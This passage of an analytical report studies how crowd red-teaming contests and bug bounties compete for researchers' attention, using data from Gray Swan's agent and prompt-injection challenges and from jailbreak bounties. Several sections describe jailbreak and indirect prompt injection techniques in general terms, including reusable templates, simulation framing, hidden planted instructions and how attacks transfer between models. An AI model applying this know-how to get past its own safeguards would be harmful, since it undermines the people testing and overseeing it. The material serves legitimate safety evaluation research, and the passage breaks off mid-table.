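### Opening a private program to everyone

A company can create a small rush of researchers by opening a private program to the public. Zrahia and colleagues (2025) examined 86 Bugcrowd programs that did this once and stayed open. They compared each program's weekly results before and after it opened, and compared the group with 2,197 programs that stayed private and 180 that had always been public.

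Researchers in public programs are usually much less experienced than those in private ones. Before their first report to a private program, researchers have on average found 97 distinct flaws on the platform and earned about $27,900. For public programs, the averages are 11 flaws and about $1,500. So when a private program goes public, we can see what it gains from a larger and mostly less skilled crowd.

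Programs that went public received many more submissions at first. The simplest comparison with programs that stayed private gives an increase of 23 submissions a week, of which about six were distinct flaws, seven were duplicates and the rest were presumably rejected. Two methods designed for programs that go public at different times give smaller increases, of about 16 submissions and three distinct flaws a week. The smaller estimates are more believable, because the first method fits a straight line to what was a short burst. By those estimates, a company has to check about five additional submissions for each additional distinct flaw.

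Most of the burst was over within three or four weeks. Activity then went back to declining at about its old pace, though from a higher level. The average of three additional flaws a week includes the burst, so the lasting gain must be smaller. Over a year, the weekly number of distinct flaws fell by about 1.9 in the opened programs, compared with 0.3 in those that had always been public.

Programs that opened later gained more. The estimates imply about three additional flaws a week for a program that opens right after its launch, and about five for one that waits a year. Only eight of the 86 programs waited more than two years, so the pattern is uncertain for waits that long. Companies also chose when to open, and some may have widened the scope or advertised the program at the same time. The regressions don't control for either.

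These gains help explain why private programs receive fewer reports as they age. The new crowd found flaws that the invited researchers had missed or ignored, and more of them in older programs, so the invited researchers hadn't run out of flaws to report. At least part of the decline must therefore come from their losing interest, and newer programs may be part of the reason. However, the analysis of these 86 programs doesn't consider severity, so the flaws may have been minor ones that experts hadn't bothered to report.

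The study also doesn't measure how much other programs lost when these programs opened. Each opened program attracted about seven to ten new researchers a week, some of whom must have been working on other Bugcrowd programs. If they neglected those programs, part of the gain was work moved from one program to another, and the comparison with programs that stayed private would slightly overstate the gain. Bugcrowd's records identify the researcher behind every submission, so the same data could show where these researchers had been working and where they went when the burst ended.

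## How do crowd red-teaming challenges put several AI models and tasks before one crowd?

A red-teaming challenge puts hundreds of targets before one crowd within a few weeks, while a bounty platform gains programs one at a time over years. The challenge's organizers also choose the number of targets. These differences should make challenges a good place to look for dilution, but organizers have published much less about who took part than bounty researchers had to work with.

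### 968 targets in a month

Gray Swan's agent challenge ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Red teamers attacked 22 models that worked as agents in simulated settings such as finance, healthcare and customer support. The organizers chose 44 things the agents must not do, such as showing a patient somebody else's medical records, and called them behaviors. If each pairing of a model and a behavior counts as one target, the challenge had 968.

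The behaviors came out in four waves, one every Saturday. As in the inbox contest, made-up names hid the models' identities. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and achieved over 62,000 breaks, an average of about 1,860 attempts and 64 breaks per target. The rules banned automated tools and second accounts, so people wrote these attempts by hand, and the participant count should be close to the number of real people.

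Gray Swan divided the $171,800 in prize money among several leaderboards and bonuses:

| What earned the prize | Total | Who could win |
|---|---|---|
| Most breaks over the whole challenge | $45,000 | Top 100 |
| Most breaks within one of the first three waves | $41,000 | Top 40 in each of the first two, top 60 in the third |
| Any break, through a shared pool | $45,000 | Anyone whose winnings reached $100 |
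| First to break one model on all of a wave's behaviors | $25,800 | One person per model and wave, at $300 each |
| Finding harmless requests that a model refuses | $10,000 | Top 20 |
| A newcomer's first break | $5,000 | First 50 new users |

These prizes encouraged red teamers to focus on different things. The weekly leaderboards favored the newest behaviors and gave latecomers a fresh start. The overall leaderboard gave people a reason to return to older behaviors. Those seem to have stayed open, since red teamers broke even the models that joined near the end on all 44 behaviors. The $300 bonus rewarded people for focusing on one model at a time. Nobody has published how much each prize changed what people did.

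The top five red teamers appear to have run out of targets. Each finished with exactly 924 breaks, and speed decided their order (Gray Swan, 2025). That total equals 21 models times 44 behaviors, one model short of the full 968 targets. They had probably broken everything that could earn them points, and one of the late models may not have counted. For these five, 968 targets in a month were not too many to cover.

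But one break per target is a low standard. Further breaks earned no points, so the leaders had little reason to look for more weaknesses in a target they had already broken. Their scores show that they broke nearly every target, but not that they searched any of them thoroughly.

The top ten people together had 8,955 breaks, at least 14 percent of the total, and won about $53,700, or 31 percent of the prize money. Only 161 people won anything.

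### Which models got the most attempts?

Attempts were spread unevenly over the models, partly because of the scoring. Once someone had broken a weak model on a behavior, they had to move on to a harder model to gain more points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the hardest models to break, received the most attempts, 118,905, or about 62 per break. Llama 3.3 70B, the easiest, received 76,228, or about 15 per break. So the crowd didn't abandon the difficult models, at least in this contest.

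The timing of a model's entry made a bigger difference. OpenAI's o3 entered toward the end and received only 13,958 attempts. Another late entry received 35,350, while every model that Gray Swan didn't list as late received at least 57,000. Gray Swan's results don't include how many people tried each model or how skilled they were.

The indirect prompt injection challenge, which included the inbox scenario, ran in late 2025 and offered $40,000. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. A trial wave had four scenarios, and two main waves added 37 more over two weeks. Three of the models couldn't process images, so they faced only 29 of the 37. The main waves therefore had about 450 targets (pairings of a model with a scenario), averaging roughly 600 attempts each, a third as many as in the agent challenge.

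Most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, according to Dziemian and colleagues. A typical model was therefore attacked by only about a third of the participants, and the average participant tried about four of the 13 models. This pattern is consistent with per-target dilution, but it could also arise if people try a few models and leave. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether participants would have spent more time on each model if there had been fewer.

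The top 50 participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, with about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. Five families of attack worked across several scenarios, and four of them each came from a single person. If two or three people like that had entered another contest instead, the challenge could have lost a good deal without a visible fall in turnout.

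The hardest model in this challenge, Claude Opus 4.5, received about 12,000 attempts, while the easiest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received about 19,600. In the spring, the hardest model got more attention than the easiest. Some people may have given up on Opus sooner, but the published figures don't show when anyone stopped.

### Does turnout follow the prize money?

Both challenges paid about $86 per participant. This would happen if people keep entering until the average prize is no longer worth their time, so that a contest with four times the money attracts four times the people. In that case, a new contest with its own prize money might not take anyone from an existing one.

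But two contests can't test this idea. They differed in length, in difficulty and in the skills they required, and any of these could have changed the turnout. Sponsors might also have offered more money because they expected a bigger crowd. Gray Swan's first contest, in September and October 2024, doesn't fit the pattern:

| Challenge | Prize money | Participants | Prize money per participant | Attempts per participant |
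|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contest, autumn 2024 | $40,000 | 631 | $63 | About 160 |
| Agent challenge, spring 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | $86 | About 900 |
| Indirect prompt injection, late 2025 | $40,000 | 464 | $86 | About 590 |

The average is also a poor guide to what most people could expect to earn, because about 92 percent of participants in the agent challenge won nothing, while the winners received about $1,070 on average. Gray Swan also promised the top ten fast-tracked job interviews at the company and at the UK AI Security Institute, which may have been worth more to some of them than the prizes.

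Comparing the first and third rows is more relevant to dilution. The prize money was the same, but turnout was 26 percent lower a year later, when red teamers had more contests to choose from. One was Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, which ran from November 1 to December 14, 2025, and offered $100,000 in cash and prizes. It very likely overlapped with the injection challenge, because the second main wave of the injection challenge included GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in mid-November.

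The larger contest may have drawn people away, but there are other possible reasons for the drop. In Machine-in-the-Middle, participants had to hack computer networks through coding agents, so it probably appealed most to people with traditional security skills. The injection challenge was also harder to take part in than the 2024 contest, where participants tried to get chatbots to produce harmful text. Attempts per person nearly quadrupled, so total effort rose even though fewer people took part.

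### Were the tasks too hard, or did people leave?

When fewer people succeed at the later tasks in a contest, the tasks may be harder, or people may have stopped trying. Only the second would mean attention had run short. Organizers can tell the two apart if they record who started each task as well as who finished it.

HackerOne and Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking exercises, kept such records for a ten-day contest in September 2025. Players faced 11 tasks, most of which involved getting an AI system to reveal protected data. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 217 of the 504 people who registered were active. About 98 percent of active players solved the easiest task, and 34 percent solved the final one.

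The 98 percent is high partly because players counted as active only after solving at least one task, which excludes anyone who tried the easiest task, failed and quit. Among everyone who registered, completion fell from 42 percent on the easiest task to 15 percent on the last.

For the final task, the records separate difficulty from attrition:

| | Solved 10 or 11 tasks | Solved fewer than 10 | All active players |
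|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the final task | 0 | 47 | 47 |
| Opened it but didn't solve it | 51 | 45 | 96 |
| Solved it | 73 | 1 | 74 |
| Total | 124 | 93 | 217 |

Of the 143 active players who didn't solve the final task, 96 (about two-thirds) had at least opened it. The best evidence that it was hard is the 51 players in the first column, who had solved ten other tasks but not this one. It was also the only task the organizers rated above easy. However, some of the 96 may have looked at it briefly and decided not to try.

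Attrition seems to have mattered more in the other ten tasks. If all 217 active players had opened all ten, there would have been at least 2,170 launches. The whole contest had 2,116 launches, at least 170 of them for the final task, which leaves at most 1,946 for the other ten. So in at least 224 cases, an active player left one of the ten easier tasks unopened. That is nearly half of the roughly 474 missing solutions, and the true share is probably higher because some players launched the same task more than once.

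The fall from 98 to 34 percent therefore happened partly because many players dropped out without trying the remaining tasks, and partly because most of those who reached the last one found it too hard. Bozdemir and colleagues emphasize the difficulty, which is fair for the final task but less so for the earlier ones.

Eleven tasks were still manageable for players who stayed. The median active player solved ten and 72 people solved all 11, so these players apparently had enough time for the whole contest. The data cover only this event, so they don't show whether the others left for another contest or for some other reason.

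### The calendar in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the injection challenge every quarter, but Gray Swan has held it more often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a company that develops openly available AI models, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August. Between the big contests, Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* offers new tasks every Wednesday, partly to train participants for those contests.

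On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, IPI Black (IPI stands for indirect prompt injection). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection put up $300,000 in prizes, and the organizers planned to release new scenarios each week through November 2. The targets were what Reflection calls production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and its tools in real products. If people entered at the earlier rate of one entrant per $86 in prizes, about 3,500 would have taken part, but no turnout figure seems to have been published yet.

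Other organizers want the same people. These are the larger contests with known dates or prizes:

| Contest | When | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's agent challenge | March 8 – April 6, 2025 | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan's Visual Vulnerabilities | Ended by May 9, 2025 | $60,000 |
| Gray Swan's Dangerous Reasoning | Began May 10, 2025 | $20,000 |
| Indirect prompt injection, first round | Three weeks in late 2025 | $40,000 |
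| Machine-in-the-Middle | November 1 – December 14, 2025 | $100,000 |
| CrowdStrike's AI security challenge | August 31 – September 29, 2026 | $100,000 |
| IPI Black | From October 20, 2026, for three weeks | $300,000 |

The prize totals for the two smaller 2025 contests come from a list on Gray Swan's platform. Gray Swan seems to have avoided running some of its own events at the same time, since Dangerous Reasoning began just after Visual Vulnerabilities ended. The security company CrowdStrike closed its challenge three weeks before IPI Black opened, which may or may not have been deliberate. The clearest likely overlap is the one in late 2025.

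Contests that don't overlap can still compete for the same people. Someone who spends September on CrowdStrike's challenge may want October off, and the 2026 injection rounds came almost monthly from April to August. But frequent contests may also keep people in practice and give newcomers more chances to start. By setting weekly tasks, Gray Swan assumes that these benefits outweigh the fatigue.

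AI companies' own bounty programs also compete with these challenges, and they normally stay open while challenges start and end. OpenAI's program pays bonuses for loyalty and for short campaigns, and one of Google's covers ways of abusing its products. Nobody appears to have published a calendar of which AI companies' bounties were accepting reports during IPI Black. Google partially paused its open-source program that October, so at least one competitor was weaker than usual, though that program mostly attracts people who look for flaws in code.

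Some of the demand for red teamers comes from private work that is not publicly listed. Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection arranged 1,000 hours of red-teaming through Handshake and another 500 through Mercor, two companies that recruit people for paid AI work. Gray Swan also recruits strong performers from its public arenas into its private ones. A red teamer who stops competing in a public challenge may have taken one of these jobs.

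### Is the pool of red teamers shrinking?

Kahn reports that Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to red-team leading models. In 2024 the targets were mostly chatbots, and the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking them. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill. Models have also become harder to break. In the first contest, good red teamers could usually break even the strongest model within about a day.

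Fredrikson runs the largest of these platforms and can see who takes part, so this is probably the best-informed public statement on the subject. It also goes against the company's interest in advertising a huge crowd. But it came with the launch of a training path for beginners, which a shortage of red teamers helps to justify, and Fredrikson didn't say how many capable people there were before or after.

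If harder work makes skilled people scarcer, each contest will get less attention from them even if it has no competitors. A smaller pool would also make dilution worse, since each new contest would compete for fewer people.

The available counts of the community don't measure this pool, which could halve while the number of Discord members stayed the same. About 15,000 people had joined the Arena's Discord channel, and Fredrikson said the number hadn't fallen but would have without a lot of work by Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, a marketing page, mentions more than 23,000 people. Only 464 entered the injection challenge, about 3 percent of the Discord figure, and 50 of them did most of the work.

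Fredrikson also expects that an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could probably become "pretty competent" at red-teaming without years of experience. If so, a shortage of red teamers should be easier to fix than a shortage of top bug hunters, though pretty competent red teamers may not be able to break the strongest models.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) described existing approaches to red-teaming as a bottleneck because they don't scale, and introduced a model trained to do the work automatically. OpenAI was promoting its own system, and its complaint covers more than public contests. Still, OpenAI would have had less reason to build the system if it could easily hire enough skilled people.

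### The missing records

As with bounty programs, the best way to detect dilution would be to track the same people across events. Nobody seems to have published that analysis for red-teaming contests, or even a count of red teamers by date, which could show whether turnout drops when another contest opens.

Some published figures come close to showing how participants divided their attention. Dziemian and colleagues give the number of people per model, but only as a total for the challenge. They also plot each model's breaks against its attempts, but don't show when the attempts took place. Bozdemir and colleagues have times for individual players, but from a single event. Gray Swan's results for the agent challenge name the top ten red teamers, so anyone could check whether the same names appear on later leaderboards. That would show who came back, but not how much time they spent or what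 else they were doing.

Gray Swan could probably answer much of this from its own records, because participants need an account and may register only once. Each wave adds targets on a known date, so a drop in attempts on older behaviors that week would show how far new tasks draw people away within a challenge. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI have the full data from the injection challenge and could make that comparison without another contest.

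## Where does the comparison between software bounties and AI red-teaming hold?

Until somebody publishes those records, most of what we know about dilution comes from software bounties. How much of it applies to AI models depends on how contests pay participants, whether testers can run out of weaknesses to find in a model, and how far work on one model helps with another. Some of these differences should make dilution milder for AI models, but the models that are hardest to break benefit least.

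### The value of joining a crowd

A bounty normally pays only the first person to report a flaw, so each researcher cares how many others are looking. Suppose each person at a target has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw worth $1,000. With N people looking, somebody finds it with probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ, and everyone is equally likely to be first:

**expected pay per person = $1,000 × (1 − 0.9ᴺ) ÷ N**

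In Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge, a break counted for everyone who achieved it, so the chance of scoring didn't depend on N:

| People at the target | Expected pay if only the first finder earns | Chance of scoring if every break counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 10% |
| 20 | $44 | 10% |
| 100 | $10 | 10% |

A bounty researcher who leaves a target with 100 people for an identical empty one expects to earn ten times as much. On the agent challenge's leaderboards for breaks, a red teamer gained nothing by moving from a crowded model to an empty one. The shared prize pool didn't reward the move either, because extra breaks on any model lowered the value of every break equally. Only the $300 bonus that Gray Swan offered the first person to break a model on all of a wave's behaviors gave people a reason to attack a neglected model. These bonuses made up 15 percent of the prize money.

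Most of the prize money gave red teamers a different reason to move between targets. An easy break scored as much as a hard one, so it made sense to collect the easy ones first. The leaders still reached the hard models because they ran out of easy targets. If new easy targets had opened faster than they could break them, they might never have reached the hard ones. So paying for every break should reduce dilution at targets that are merely crowded, but could worsen it at hard ones. Nobody seems to have tested this by changing the pay rule while keeping the targets the same.

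Other AI contests have payment rules closer to those of software bounties. The rules of the 2024 contest, Gray Swan's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Arena*, offered $1,000 to the first person to break each of 20 models, and $2,000 for each of the last five, so three-quarters of the $40,000 rewarded being first. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) promised $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry safety questions. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a contest on attacking an email assistant in which teams earned bonuses for early solutions and for levels that few others solved. Evidence from bounties should apply better to these contests than to the agent challenge.

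### Do a model's weaknesses run out?

Once a company fixes a software flaw, nobody else can find it. But an AI model normally stays the same throughout a challenge, so a trick that works in the first week still works in the second. In the injection challenge, Dziemian and colleagues found that each model's total number of breaks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts.

This doesn't prove that the weaknesses were inexhaustible, because the second main wave added new scenarios partway through and red teamers could reuse a successful attack with a few words changed. For several of the weaker models, breaks came faster for a while, somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that people had found effective strategies and were reusing them.

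If breaks arrive at a steady rate, a model that loses half its attempts also loses half its breaks. A bounty program would lose less, because some of the departing researchers would have reported duplicates. In the earlier example with ten researchers, half the hours still produced 70 percent of the distinct findings. Per-target dilution should therefore be stronger for AI models when measured by the number of breaks. But many of the lost breaks might only have exposed the same weakness with different wording.

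### What counts as a distinct break?

The injection challenge's results give very different totals depending on the definition:

| What counts as one finding | Number |
|---|---|
| A new wording of a successful attack on a given model and scenario | 8,648 |
| A pairing of model and scenario that somebody broke | About 380 |
| A strategy | 27 |

The second figure is an estimate. The organizers kept up to nine successful attacks for each pairing, 2,679 in all, and report an average of seven. For the third figure, they used AI models to label and group the strategies, then finalized the list by hand. The average attempt combined about four of the 27 strategies, so even this list doesn't match each break to a single weakness. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge they don't know the right way to remove repeated uses of one strategy.

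The definition also affects how much the testing of a model seems to suffer when people leave. Gemini 2.5 Pro had roughly 1,670 breaks and Claude Opus 4.5 about 60, a 28-fold difference. But red teamers broke Gemini in all 37 main scenarios and Opus in 13, less than a threefold difference. If half the crowd had left, the remaining red teamers would have found hundreds fewer breaks in Gemini, but they would probably still have broken it in nearly every scenario. Opus averaged fewer than five breaks in each scenario where it failed, so a smaller crowd could easily have failed to break it in some of them.

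HackerOne lets software bounty programs treat two reports as duplicates if one repair resolves both. An AI company could test for duplicates in a similar way, by training a model to resist one attack and checking which others stop working. The result would depend on how the company trained the model, since the same attack can lead to a narrow repair or a broad one. Neither of the two big Gray Swan studies includes such a test.

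Breaks are also less repeatable than software flaws. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. The success rate was at least 50 percent for the Claude and GPT models and for some of the weaker models. Bounty-style triage rejects flaws that nobody can reproduce, so it would have rejected some of the 8,648 breaks, or at least sent them back for more evidence.

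Organizers can define a finding more clearly by asking for something more general. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* targets universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get a model to break its rules whatever the request. OpenAI's rule that one prompt must work on all ten questions has a similar effect. The DEF CON contest that CSET describes targeted major flaws in a model instead of isolated tricks.

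Other contests are much looser about what counts as distinct. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the study of Microsoft's email contest, counts 208,095 "unique" attack submissions from 839 participants, or about 250 each, and few people have that many separate ideas for attacking an email assistant. The agent challenge used two standards. It counted breaks separately for each model and behavior, but anyone reporting harmless requests that a model refused had to submit "meaningfully distinct" ones, regardless of model or behavior.

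### When one attack works on several models

An attack that breaks one model often breaks others too. Dziemian and colleagues tested this transfer by running the 2,679 attacks on all 13 models in the challenge and two additional ones. Success depended heavily on which model each attack had originally broken:

| Model the attacks originally broke | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
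|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 12% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Over the whole set, attacks worked 53 percent of the time on Qwen and 2.5 percent of the time on Opus. Without the attacks that people had already used successfully against Opus, its rate falls below 2 percent.

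Whether a second model competes with the first or helps it depends on what the time spent there brings back:

**breaks gained at A from an hour on B = breaks found per hour on B × share that also work on A**

If an hour on B produces more findings for A than an hour on A would have, opening B helps A even when it takes all of someone's time. The injection challenge allows a rough version of this comparison, using attempts instead of hours. A thousand attempts on Opus produced about five breaks. Trying each of those five on the other 12 models would have produced roughly 26 to 49 more. Spending the thousand attempts directly on those models would have produced about 33, at their average success rate. So the weaker models lost little when people concentrated on Opus, although five attacks would cover fewer scenarios than 33 separate breaks.

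The reverse, attacking weaker models to find breaks that also work on Opus, is much less favorable. A thousand attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced about ten breaks, and only one or two of those would also have worked on Opus. The same number of direct attempts on Opus would have produced five. Breaks found on a GPT or Grok model would be even less likely to work on Opus, and those found on Qwen would not work on it at all. Adding weak models to a contest can therefore draw effort away from a strong one without producing any breaks that work on it.

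*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same asymmetry in the agent challenge. It also found that models from the same company tended to share weaknesses, so two related models should compete less for attention than two unrelated ones. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, puts transfer in that contest at 15 to 50 percent, depending on the model. A single average of these rates would hide how little the most robust models gain.

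Attacks also transferred between tasks. In the agent challenge, a single template with the harmful request swapped in broke Gemini 1.5 Flash on 58 percent of the behaviors and Llama 3.3 70B on 33 percent. In the injection challenge, one template that presented everything as a simulation worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. But the most successful strategies depended on whether the agent used ordinary tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. Only one strategy ranked in the top three for more than one of these kinds of agent. Adding a shopping task to a set of shopping tasks should therefore require less extra attention than adding a coding task.

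These rates may exaggerate how much one discovery is worth because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. Someone may have developed an attack on a weak model and improved it until it broke Opus, so the final attack naturally worked on both. The weak model would then have served as practice for the strong one, a benefit the transfer rates don't capture. The times of each person's attempts would show how often this happened.

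The agent challenge also required participants to keep their breaks private until 30 days after it ended, so until then a discovery helped only the person who made it. The organizers could still rerun everyone's attacks afterward, and they found that attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which weren't part of the contest. A software company can rarely gain so directly from researchers' work on another company's product unless the two products share a component.

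### The cost of changing targets

A bounty researcher who changes programs must often learn how another company's systems work. In the injection challenge, a red teamer could choose another model from a list and paste in the same attack. The organizers supplied the conversation, the place for the hidden text and the exact action the agent had to take, all of which a real attacker would have to discover. Changing scenarios took more work than changing models, because the red teamer had to read a new conversation and write a message to fit it.

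When switching targets takes this little effort, people leave a target more readily but lose little time doing so. That should increase dilution per target and reduce total dilution. The earlier example of an expert who needs 20 hours to learn each system hardly applies to someone switching between chat windows.

The comparison applies better to the newer contests, whose agent tasks demand more technical skill. Reflection writes that Gray Swan designs its recurring injection scenarios to match the difficulty of real coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks. Kahn reports that the Arena's rules also require a person to drive each agent under test, so participants can't leave several running unattended. As preparation takes longer, red teamers should move less often and lose more when they do, as bug hunters do. Nobody has published how long this preparation takes, so the size of the change is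 uncertain.

A team can save effort by dividing the work. Cuevas and colleagues interviewed the top five teams from a two-week, 124-problem security contest in 2019. The teams assigned problems by specialty, so they duplicated less work and not everyone had to learn everything. Participants in Gray Swan's agent challenge couldn't share their breaks, so each person had to master a new kind of task or skip it.

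### Do the same people do both?

Some bug bounty hunters also red-team AI models, but nobody has published a count. Gray Swan described the participants in its 2024 contest as "hackers and bug bounty hunters", but in another announcement it mentioned writers, lawyers and students among its best red teamers. Gray Swan was trying to recruit beginners with that announcement, so it had reason to emphasize people from other fields. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) was open to people with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

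A new software bounty can draw people away from an AI challenge only if some bug hunters also red-team AI models. This overlap is becoming more likely because agent tasks are growing more technical, which favors people who already know security. Anthropic's program also runs through HackerOne, where bug hunters can see it alongside software bounties. Software bounties and AI challenges will therefore probably compete more for the same people.

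Money isn't the only reason people take part. *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers* describes Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at the games company Blizzard, who started breaking models for fun and entered more than 1,000 challenges on the Arena in almost a year. Tsun-Han Chiang, a third-prize winner in Microsoft's contest who trains language models for a living, told Microsoft that the competition was a chance to learn about attacks and defenses. People like them may take part more when more contests open, as some bug hunters with spare time presumably do.

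Job prospects give people a reason to concentrate on one platform. By June 2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from its participants (Gray Swan, 2025). It also gives participants profiles that show their results to employers, much as HackerOne displays reputation scores. Someone building such a profile has less reason to leave for a rival platform but a strong reason to enter the next challenge on the same one, so these motives don't clearly make dilution stronger or weaker than it is for bounties.

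### How far the bounty evidence carries

| Feature of AI challenges | Dilution at one AI model, compared with a software program | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for every break | Weaker at crowded targets, possibly stronger at hard ones | Contest rules and arithmetic |
| Weaknesses that nobody fixes during the contest | Stronger, if every break counts | Steady rise in breaks in one contest |
| Transfer between models | Weaker for easily broken models, little different for the hardest | Reruns of 2,679 attacks |
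| Cheap switching | Stronger, though with less loss in total | Contest design, no direct measurement |
| Skills and motives | About the same | Hiring figures and individual accounts |

A skeptic could fairly object that 13 AI models aren't like 13 companies, whose software has different flaws that must each be discovered separately. One person's attack template can break nine models in half the scenarios, and the organizers can then test every attack on every model with little effort, including models that received few attempts. On this view, we can learn almost nothing about a red-teaming contest from estimates of how many reports a HackerOne program loses to each new rival, because a model can gain findings from attacks developed on other models.

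This objection is convincing for weak models, which need little skilled attention. It fails for a model like Opus because so few attacks written for other models work on it. People have to attack it directly, and few are likely to succeed. Fifty people did most of the work in the injection challenge, and when one of them spends an hour on another contest, that hour isn't spent testing Opus. A software company loses time in the same way when its best researcher tries a new bounty program.

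The closest software parallel to breaks of a robust AI model is the small number of serious flaws that only experts find, but the HackerOne studies mostly counted reports of every kind. Google's experience after it raised its rewards is a better guide, since its most valuable findings increased far more than the total. A contest could likewise gain or lose most of its important findings on a robust model with little change in its total number of breaks.

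## Can a model look safe because too few skilled people attacked it?

If a company's bug bounty program loses its best researchers, the company will miss some flaws, but it seldom presents a short list of reports as proof that its software is secure. People do treat a low number of successful attacks in an AI challenge as proof that the model is safe. If the experts who could have broken a model were working on something else, its results look the same as those of a model they tried and failed to break.

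### What a clean result proves

Suppose two models are equally weak, and skilled red teamers break each of them about once per 100 hours. If breaks come at random and at a steady rate:

**chance of no break = e^(−hours ÷ 100)**

After 300 skilled hours, the chance that nobody has broken a model is about 5 percent. After 30 hours, it is about 74 percent. So if two models are equally easy to break, but one gets 300 hours and the other gets 30, there is about a 70 percent chance that people break only the first, making the second look safer.

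The same formula shows how much a clean result rules out. The chance of no break falls to 5 percent when the break rate multiplied by the hours is about 3, which gives the "rule of three":

**no break in n hours means a rate below about 3 ÷ n, with 95 percent confidence**

A model that withstands 30 hours of attack may still break as often as once every 10 hours, while one that withstands 300 hours probably breaks less than once every 100 hours.

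The rule also works with attempts. Reflection planted a hidden instruction in 949 simulated tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never carried it out, so its failure rate on that test is probably below 0.3 percent. But every task used the same message, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the message after each failure. Reflection also warns that zero successes in this test don't mean a zero failure rate against other attacks.

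In the indirect prompt injection challenge, red teamers failed to break Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 main scenarios. They made about 12,000 attempts, or some 320 per scenario if spread evenly. By the rule of three, zero breaks in 320 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.9 percent, which is higher than attackers' overall success rate of 0.5 percent against Opus. An unbroken scenario may therefore be no safer than an average one. But luck alone probably doesn't explain all 24. If every scenario had a true rate of 0.5 percent, we would expect about seven to remain unbroken. Either some scenarios were much harder than others, or people concentrated their attempts on a few of them.

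### When the last two days matter most

The rule of three assumes a steady rate, but people get better at attacking a system as they learn how it works. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demo that shows how misleading that assumption can be. For a week in February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude with added classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours trying.

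Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so a demo that ended then would have recorded no successes. Four participants passed them in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak. If people spread their hours evenly over the week, they worked about 2,600 hours in the first five days without a success. The rule of three would have put the success rate below one per 880 hours, but in the last two days it was about one per 260. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted more skilled people or more effort.

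Total hours also don't show how long each person kept going. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 183 active participants in an earlier bounty on the same kind of defense spent 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, an average of 26 hours each. In later tests, four universal jailbreaks of a similar defense took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one found for an improved version took 100. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours, then 4,720 hours from people who stop after 26 are much weaker evidence of safety than the same total from 47 people who each stay for 100.

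### What outside experts found

The later tests appear in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count a high-risk vulnerability when an attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The amount of testing differed between versions of the defense, so they compare vulnerabilities per query instead of raw counts:

| Version of the defense | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
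|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cheap screen, then a closer check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Raw counts make the second version look better than the third, although their rates are almost identical. But a rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain. If the everyday version were as weak as the first, 198,000 queries would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be 12 percent. If it were only as good as the third version, that chance would be 48 percent. So the defense has probably improved since the first version, but the apparent improvement from the third version to the everyday one could easily be luck.

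Dividing by queries doesn't correct for the skill of the people who sent them. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is the best direct evidence that a defense can look stronger than it is because of who tested it, though it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the experts' skill and how much from their tools or time.

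### How the mix of attackers changes the score

Challenges usually rank models by attack success rate. Fewer attempts don't in themselves lower this rate, but fewer attempts by experts do. Suppose experts break model A in 5 percent of their attempts and novices in 0.5 percent. Model B is somewhat weaker, with rates of 6 and 0.6 percent:

| Case | Expert attempts | Novice attempts | Breaks | Attack success rate |
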